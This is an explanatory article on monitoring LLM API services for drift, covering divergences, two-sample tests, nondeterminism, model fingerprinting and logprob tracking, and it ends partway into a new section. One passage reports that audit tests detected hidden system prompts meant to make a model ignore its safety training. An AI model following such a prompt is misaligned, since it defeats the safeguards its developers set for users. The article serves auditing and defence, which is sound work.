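# Monitoring a large language model for drift: which outputs and activations to measure, and what to compare them with

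## What counts as drift in a language model, and what can be measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next. Companies run these models as services, which customers' programs call through an application programming interface (API). The text a service returns depends on the model's weights, the instructions that the company places in front of every request (the system prompt), and the software and hardware that do the arithmetic. Any of these can change while the name of the service stays the same. The company may retrain the model, store its weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) to save money, edit the system prompt, or accidentally introduce a fault. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of whatever someone measures on the service. Monitoring for drift means comparing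 recent measurements (the current window) with earlier ones (the reference window), which may come from a past period or a particular model version.

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first to August 5, when a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests until a routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. On August 25, a misconfiguration on another type of hardware began giving high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. At about the same time, a rewrite of the code that selects each token exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the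 most probable token from consideration.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem. Anthropic says its tests were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so these barely change a benchmark score. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

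Outsiders had documented changes in commercial models two years earlier. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had mostly stopped writing out the steps that the prompt asked for, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on such a set regardless of the model's arithmetic ability. The coding result depended on how the programs were scored. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered dropped from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks,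 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March.

As a control, the researchers in the same study ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, compared with 27% between the two versions. Comparing two independent samples from an unchanged model is a null test, and the difference it finds is the noise floor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls the 2.8% and 7.0% figures the closest published counterpart of its own null test. It also describes a 2026 experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of the behavioural studies it reviews, including Chen's, reports the resolution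 of its measurement. A common measure of resolution is the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a design would detect with a given probability, usually 80%.

### From prompt to token

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A token's position is its place in the prompt or response, counted from the start of that text. The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using information from earlier positions. These vectors are called activations, or hidden representations, and there is one for each layer at each position. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers computes about 131 million of these numbers for a text of 1,000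 tokens.

Only the last layer's vector at the final position feeds directly into the choice of the next token. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write it as $r$. Multiplying it by a matrix $W$ and adding a vector $b$ gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z = Wr + b$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

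$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads across tokens. At $T = 1$ the result is the model's next-token distribution, and the logarithms of its entries are the logprobs. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, most likely "Paris" here, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Many services discard the least probable tokens before drawing. Anthropic, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

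A fault can enter at any of these points and leave the earlier ones intact. Anthropic's compiler bug affected the selection step, so the text could be wrong even when the activations and logits were correct. Someone tracking activations could have detected the bug only indirectly, after the odd tokens had gone back into the model as context. Small changes to the weights, by contrast, change the activations and logits immediately but often leave the most probable token, and therefore the text, unchanged.

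### Who can read which measurement

Researchers distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the user gets only text. With grey-box access, the API also returns token log probabilities. With white-box access, the user has the weights and can record all the activations between input and output.

| Measurement | What one token position yields | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
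| Generated text | One token | Any user of the API |
| Top logprobs | The probabilities of up to 20 leading tokens | Users of APIs that return them |
| Logits and full next-token distribution | One number for each vocabulary entry | Operator with the weights |
| Activations | One vector for each layer | Operator with the weights |

Grey-box access is patchy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 at each position. Access seems to be shrinking among the leading closed models, and outsiders can see only the text from many of the most widely used ones. Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but a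 developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides no logprobs for its GPT-5 models and Anthropic has never provided any. The claim about OpenAI is a little too broad, because developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got error messages from several models in the series but still received some logprobs from GPT-5.1.

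The operator has one more advantage, which is a view of the requests. An outside user knows only what he or she has sent.

### Input drift and model drift

Write $x$ for a request and $y$ for the response. The joint distribution of everything that passes through the service splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Input drift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of requests people send. Model drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of outputs the model and its serving system return for a given request.

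Suppose a service receives programming and medical questions, and the model declines to answer 2% of the programming questions and 30% of the medical ones. In January, 90% of the requests concern programming, so the overall refusal rate is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 4.8\%$. In February, the share of medical questions rises to 40%, and the refusal rate almost triples to $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 13.2\%$, although the model has not changed. In March, the provider retrains the model, which now declines no programming questions and 12% of the medical ones. With the same mix of requests as in February, the overall rate returns to $0.4 \times 0.12 = 4.8\%$. A chart of the overall rate would show the same value in January and March, although both the mix of requests and the model have changed.

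An operator can separate changes in the model from changes in the mix of requests by comparing refusal rates within each kind of request. Alternatively, an operator or an outsider can repeatedly send the model a fixed set of prompts, called a probe set, which holds the input distribution $p(x)$ constant.

The factorisation comes from an older literature on "concept drift" in data streams. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, say that a process has drift if two moments picked at random have a positive chance of following different distributions. They report that a change in $p(x)$ is usually called virtual drift and a change in $p(y \mid x)$ real drift. In work on data streams, $y$ is the correct label, rather than the model's own output as it is when monitoring a language model, and the usual worry is that a fixed model becomes outdated as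 the world changes.

We can choose how much of the prompt to count as the input $x$ and how much as part of the system. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. If $x$ is only the user's message, this was model drift, even if the weights did not change. This convention is more useful to anyone outside the company, since the user did nothing differently.

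Hinder and colleagues also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. It can be abrupt, incremental (the distribution itself moves smoothly), gradual (samples come from an old and a new distribution in changing proportions) or reoccurring. Anthropic's routing error was gradual in this sense, because each request went to either a correct server or a wrong one, and the share sent to a wrong server rose from 0.8% to 16%.

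### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A divergence is a number that states how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is the average extra surprise, on data from $P$, for someone who expected $Q$. For the January and February refusal rates, $P = (0.048, 0.952)$ and $Q = (0.132, 0.868)$, it is 0.039. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.053, because KL is not symmetric. Adding the two values, computed over a fixed set of categories, gives the Population Stability Index (PSI), which is 0.093 here.

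KL has an awkward property for monitoring. If some category turns up in the current window and never did in the reference window, the divergence of current from reference is infinite, however rare the category. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average $M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

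It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For the refusal rates it is 0.011.

These formulas need the probabilities themselves, and for whole responses nobody has them. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are about $10^{255}$ possible sequences of 50 tokens, so two samples of responses may not share a single identical text even when they come from the same model. What people have is samples, and a two-sample test decides from samples whether two distributions are the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the problem up for language models. A user draws prompts from a distribution $\pi(x)$, collects responses from a reference $P$ and from the API under test $Q$, and tests the null hypothesis

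$$H_0: \ \pi(x)P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)Q(y \mid x)$$

The same $\pi$ appears on both sides, so any difference is model drift. The reference can be published weights or the same API at an earlier date. The user sets the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and wants high power, meaning a high probability of detecting a real change.

The Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) is a distance suited to such samples. It starts from a kernel $k(y, y')$, a function that scores how similar two items are. For two distributions over responses,

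$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w, w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, w)]$$

where $y, y'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $w, w'$ are independent draws from $Q$. If items resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble items from the other sample, the distributions differ. To estimate it, one replaces each expectation by an average over pairs and leaves out the pairing of an item with itself; *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) writes out this unbiased form for samples of unequal size, the usual case when a long reference window meets a short current one.

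The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. A kernel that scores 1 when two responses are both refusals or both answers, and 0 otherwise, yields a squared MMD of 0.014 for the refusal rates, but it cannot detect changes in wording alone. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that a "characteristic" kernel can capture any difference, because the MMD is then zero only if the distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues point out that such kernels can need many samples, and they preferred a simpler one that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

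MMD also shows why a partial fault is hard to find. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to a faulty server, the MMD between the old and new traffic is exactly $\varepsilon$ times the MMD between correct and faulty servers. If the faulty servers behaved the same way on both dates, the MMD at 0.8% misrouting was one twentieth of its value at 16%, and the squared MMD, which the usual estimator targets, was 1/400 of its value at 16%.

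Whether an observed distance is large enough to matter depends on how much it varies by chance, and a permutation test measures this from the data. It pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them again into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "current" are arbitrary and the true split should look like any other. With $S$ for the observed statistic and $S^{(b)}$ for its value after shuffle $b$ of $B$,

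$$\hat p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } S^{(b)} \ge S}{B}$$

is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If 12 of 1,000 do, $\hat p = 0.012$, and a test at the 5% level reports a change. Any statistic will serve. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the difference between two samples in the average logprob of each token, averaged in turn over the tokens.

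### Why an unchanged model gives varying results

Sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt can return different text. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. Decoding at temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, always picks the leading token, so the same prompt should return the same text every time.

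A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at that setting. There were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

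This happens because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The reason the order changes from one request to the next is disputed. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point to the varying scheduling of parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab calls this explanation incomplete. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results, and computing a response usually involves no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

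The lab attributes the variation to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software splits its long sums differently depending on the number of requests. Batch size depends on server load, which no single user can observe or control. The lab's own experiment supports this explanation: with routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 even after some optimisation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed removes the randomness of sampling but not the numerical variation, which needs a separate remedy.

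Small rounding differences can have large effects on long responses. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both standard deviations fell to zero with 32-bit arithmetic. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On another mathematics benchmark with 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was 1 point. In one case they traced, the most likely next token was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens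 are almost tied as the most likely first output.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, four types of processor and 50 runs per configuration. They tracked the ten most probable tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The large variations occurred in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, grew with batch size, and were similar on all four processors. Mid-range probabilities vary most because of the softmax. A small change $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The token's logprob, however, changes by about $(1-p)\,\delta$,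 which is close to $\delta$ when the token is unlikely. Numerical noise too small to notice in an unlikely token's probability therefore still shows up in its logprob.

Commercial services add their own variation. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and successive requests to a large API are likely to reach different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the returned logprobs fluctuated around stable averages. An alarm that fires at any difference would fire constantly, so its threshold has to reflect the noise floor of the particular service. Some apparent noise is also small-scale drift. If a provider moves a tenth of its traffic to a new type of chip, the distribution of answers changes even if each answer stays within the range users have already seen.

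## What can be learned from generated text and token probabilities?

A benchmark score is the coarsest measurement of a model's output because it reduces each response to right or wrong and then averages the results. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in January and February, and ten answers change from right to wrong while ten others change from wrong to right. The score stays the same, although a fifth of the results have changed.

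Gao and colleagues raise two further objections to benchmarks. Auditors usually run them with greedy decoding, so the answer does not change if the leading token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, but people who use the service at temperature 1 get a different mix of responses. Benchmark questions also tend to have short answers, while many users want long passages of code or prose. On a set of programming problems, the researchers found that differences in accuracy between versions of Llama models correlated only moderately with the MMD between their outputs ($R^2 = 0.39$). In one comparison, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

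Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project ran a set of them on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, uses the text itself. Their standard set-up has 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. They collect 250 completions each from the reference and the API under test, an average of 10 per prompt, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens.

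The next step is to score the similarity of each pair of completions. For prompts $x, x'$ and completions $y, y'$, the score is

$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \mathbf{1}\{x = x'\}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The first factor is 1 if both completions answer the same prompt and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the positions at which they have the same token, up to the maximum length $L$. This is a Hamming-type kernel, named after the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. If every word and comma is a token, "born in Queens, New York" and "born in New York City" score 2, because only "born" and "in" appear at the same positions in both.

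These scores give the estimated MMD, and a permutation test turns it into a p-value. A user who can draw freely from the reference can instead repeat the comparison many times with both samples from the reference, and count how often the result is at least as large as the original estimate. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions in their simulations.

The test compared completions from a model's full-precision weights with completions from 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model, and from a version with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. With 250 completions on each side and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Power was much lower for the 16-bit versions than for the others. A kernel that scores 1 only for identical completions needed more samples.

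The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. After one pass through 1,000 examples, its power exceeded 50%, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. The prompts therefore don't have to match the subject of the fine-tuning. The test detected replacement with a different model more easily. Its power was 100% for every pair of models except those within the Llama family. For the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, it was about 75%.

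In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all serving Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's released weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and counted it as failing only if it failed both comparisons. They repeated this ten times and flagged endpoints that failed at least half the time. They flagged 11 of the 31. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than $1 even at the most expensive endpoint.

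Passing does not prove that an endpoint serves the original weights. Together AI, one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this sort, said it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. (One of the paper's three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.)

Counting matches by position is also sensitive to small formatting differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the string test rejected one provider's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one place because they were comparing characters rather than tokens. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

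### Ranking responses against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues' own method, the rank-based uniformity test, requires a trusted copy of the model on the tester's hardware. The tester sends a prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times, then uses the local copy to score all 101 responses. At each position in a response, the tester ranks the vocabulary from most to least probable according to the local copy and finds the rank of the token that the response contains. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. A three-token response with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores $(0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46$, and a response containing only the most probable tokens scores 0.

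The tester then finds where the API's response falls among the 100 local ones. If 80 local responses have lower scores and 4 have the same score, the result $r$ is a random number between 0.80 and 0.84. If the API serves the same model, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A version that picks improbable tokens too often gives values bunched near 1. If the results of $n$ prompts were spread perfectly evenly, the $i$-th smallest would be $(i - 0.5)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic $W$ measures how far the sorted results $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$ are from these points:

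$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Each prompt goes to the API only once, so the tester can use ordinary user questions, which a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as a test.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the string test, giving each 100 API requests. They routed a varying share of the requests to an altered model and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and the string test 0.21 to 0.63. For 8-bit versions of two of these models, the rank test scored 0.049, no better than chance, and the string test did little better. Both tests reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, with the rank test scoring 0.86 to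 0.90.

The method requires a local copy of the model, so outside testers can use it only if the weights are published and they have the hardware to run them. An operator monitoring its own service already has the weights and the hardware.

### One-word answers

Short responses can be enough to tell one model from another. When asked for a random number, language models give some numbers much more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked several models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

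Bruckner's full set has ten such tasks, including random letters, favourite colours and coin flips, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He put these 40 questions to 165 models on OpenRouter for a total of $34.44. A model's fingerprint is its 40 distributions of answers. He compares two fingerprints by averaging the JS divergence over the 40 questions, using base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 1 rather than $\ln 2$. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between two providers serving nominally the same model, and 0.463 between different models.

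To verify a model's identity, the user sets a threshold and rejects any endpoint whose distance from the reference exceeds it. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, Bruckner's procedure rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of the others. With eight questions, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6%. A daily check with a 7.3% false-alarm rate would give about two false alarms a month, so an operator would need a higher threshold and would miss more substitutions. These error rates apply to telling different models apart. Bruckner did not measure how well the method detects small changes to one model, or how fingerprints shift over several months.

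Bruckner found large differences between providers. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. He describes these pairs as differing more than two different models typically do, which overstates the result, because the 5th percentile exceeds the distances for only the most similar 5% of model pairs. The median distance between different models is 0.463. The largest distance between providers, 0.716 for two versions of a small Llama model, did exceed that median.

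Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn the same idea into a test with a p-value. They spread 250 requests over five questions that have a fixed list of permitted answers. Each question gives its own p-value $p_j$, and the Cauchy combination test merges them:

$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\big(\pi(0.5 - p_j)\big), \qquad p = 0.5 - \frac{\arctan C}{\pi}$$

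If the five values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined value is 0.005. Strong evidence from one question is therefore enough, even if there is none from the other four. With a reference already stored, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis.

Bruckner's method does not work for models that always reason before they answer, because the visible word then depends on the hidden reasoning. He excluded these models from his survey.

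### Tracking log probabilities

An API that returns logprobs gives a token's probability directly, while generated text only allows it to be estimated from repeated samples. Suppose a change raises the probability of one token from 30% to 31%. Detecting this with 80% power at the 5% level by counting how often the token appears would require about 33,000 responses in each window. Comparing average logprobs would require about 37 responses in each window if numerical noise gives the token's logprob a standard deviation of 0.05.

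Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues base their method, logprob tracking, on this difference. They send the single letter "x", which is one or two tokens depending on the tokenizer, and request one output token with the $k$ highest logprobs. They repeat this $N$ times in each window. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so even a prompt unrelated to the new training data should give slightly different logprobs afterwards.

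The $k$ leading tokens may vary from one response to the next. If a token appears in some responses but not in others, its logprob is unknown where it is missing, but it cannot be higher than the lowest one returned. Chauvin and colleagues fill the gap with that lowest value. They then average each token's logprobs within each window. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for the averages of token $i$, and $n$ for the number of different tokens seen in either window, the statistic is

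$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

In this example, an API returns only the top two logprobs, and each window contains four responses. Three different tokens appear in total. The values in brackets fill in for logprobs the API didn't return.

| Response | "The" | "It" | "You" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | (−1.20) |
| Reference 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | (−1.18) |
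| Reference 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 | (−1.22) |
| Reference 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | (−1.20) |
| Current 1 | −0.60 | −1.50 | (−1.50) |
| Current 2 | −0.62 | (−1.48) | −1.48 |
| Current 3 | −0.58 | −1.52 | (−1.52) |
| Current 4 | −0.60 | −1.50 | (−1.50) |

The averages are −0.50, −1.20 and −1.20 in the reference window, and −0.60, −1.50 and −1.50 in the current one. This gives $S = (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3 = 0.23$.

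There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two groups of four. Only the true split and its mirror image give a value as high as 0.23, so the exact p-value is $2/70 = 0.029$, and the change is significant at the 5% level. With three responses in each window, there would be only 20 splits, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however large the change. With ten in each, there would be 184,756 splits.

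The filled values can be misleading about individual tokens. In the reference window, "The" and "It" together have a probability of about 91%, so "You" has at most 9%. Its probability rises to 23% in the second current response, but its average in the calculation falls from −1.20 to −1.50. The test is still valid, because the same rule applies to both windows and shuffling accounts for it. But $S$ shows only that something changed, and an operator who wants to know which tokens gained probability should look at the values the API returned.

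### Testing the methods on small changes

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change each method can detect. They used it to make 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 variants. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. The examples were real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what these models already produce, which makes the fine-tuning hard to detect. Other variants had random noise added to every weight, or had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed.

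The researchers compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For MMLU, they compared accuracy question by question so that gains on some questions did not cancel out losses on others. Every test used ten responses per prompt from each side of the comparison. They ran 1,000 tests of each original model against itself and 1,000 against each variant, and summarised the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a variant gives a larger statistic than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

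| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 MMLU questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. The token counts imply one response per prompt per hour, so each test pools 20 hours of data. Logprob tracking is far cheaper, but its AUC is only slightly higher than MMLU's, and the intervals overlap.

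The difference was clearer for the smallest changes. Logprob tracking had an AUC of at least 0.9 even when a variant had lost only about one weight in 1,000. The MMLU questions reached that AUC only when one weight in 16 was lost, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Model Equality Testing's low overall AUC does not contradict the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues found, because most of the changes they tested were larger than many of those in TinyChange.

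The MMLU baseline did better than the test on the full text. It had four times as many prompts, and its temperature of 0.1 probably helped too. Near a tie between two tokens, a small change in their logits shifts the output probabilities ten times as much at that temperature as at temperature 1. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later used border inputs to exploit this effect, and detected changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only methods.

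TinyChange includes no quantised models, although quantisation is among the changes that users most often suspect. The only numerical noise came from mixing the test prompts with other requests on the researchers' own servers. A commercial service may also send successive requests to different hardware, so logprob tracking is likely to be less sensitive there.

All three methods had trouble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small additional matrices. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. On the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But they used the same very low learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for both. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA on 500 examples with a learning rate 100 times higher, and their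 rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data. LoRA is therefore hard to detect when it changes the model very little, but a provider who used it to alter a model's behaviour noticeably would probably be easier to catch.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Logprob tracking is cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Every hour, they computed $S$ between two adjacent windows of 24 responses, in effect comparing one day with the day before. They reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its average for that endpoint, with the average and standard deviation calculated over a running window of 100 values.

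They found 37 changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are public. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

These figures count only large changes, those with $S$ above 1.0. At that threshold, the average logprob of a token has moved by 1, which corresponds to its probability rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would have excluded the change in the three-token example, with $S = 0.23$, and many of the small changes that the same method detected in the laboratory. The count of zero for OpenAI therefore does not show that its models stayed the same. The researchers chose a strict rule because they had no way to check the alarms. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did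 not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### What these methods miss, and what an alarm means

The main limit on logprob tracking is access, since only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned logprobs. Some newer closed models also return fewer logprobs per position than older ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 returned up to 20, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

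Logprobs computed before the server picks a token miss faults in how it picks the token, such as Anthropic's compiler bug. Tests on sampled text could detect that bug. A method that uses only the first token will miss changes that take effect later in the response, such as a new setting that makes the model stop sooner.

A detected change is not necessarily harmful. At one endpoint in the field study, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration, such as the system prompt, could make their test reject an endpoint that still served the right model. Chauvin's blog post *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes one alarm that had a public explanation. In January, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter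 Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters. The answers may well have improved, but a developer who had adapted a program to the old model would still want to know about the change.

Different tests can also disagree about the same endpoint. *AgentProv* (2026) compares three tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints. Model Equality Testing found a difference at eight, and the rank-based uniformity test at seven. The third test, which checks which software tool a model chooses to call for a given task, found a difference at only two. *AgentProv* attributes this to hidden system prompts and formatting, which change the wording of responses but often not the choice of tool. The third test may be the most relevant for someone running an automated assistant that depends on those choices. But its low count could also mean that it is less sensitive, so the count alone does not show that the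 other differences were harmless.

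## At which positions in a response does a change appear?

Logprob tracking measures only the first token of a response, and Model Equality Testing adds up matches over 50 tokens, so neither shows where in a response a change occurs. An operator who has the weights of both versions of a model can locate the change by computing a divergence between the two at each token position.

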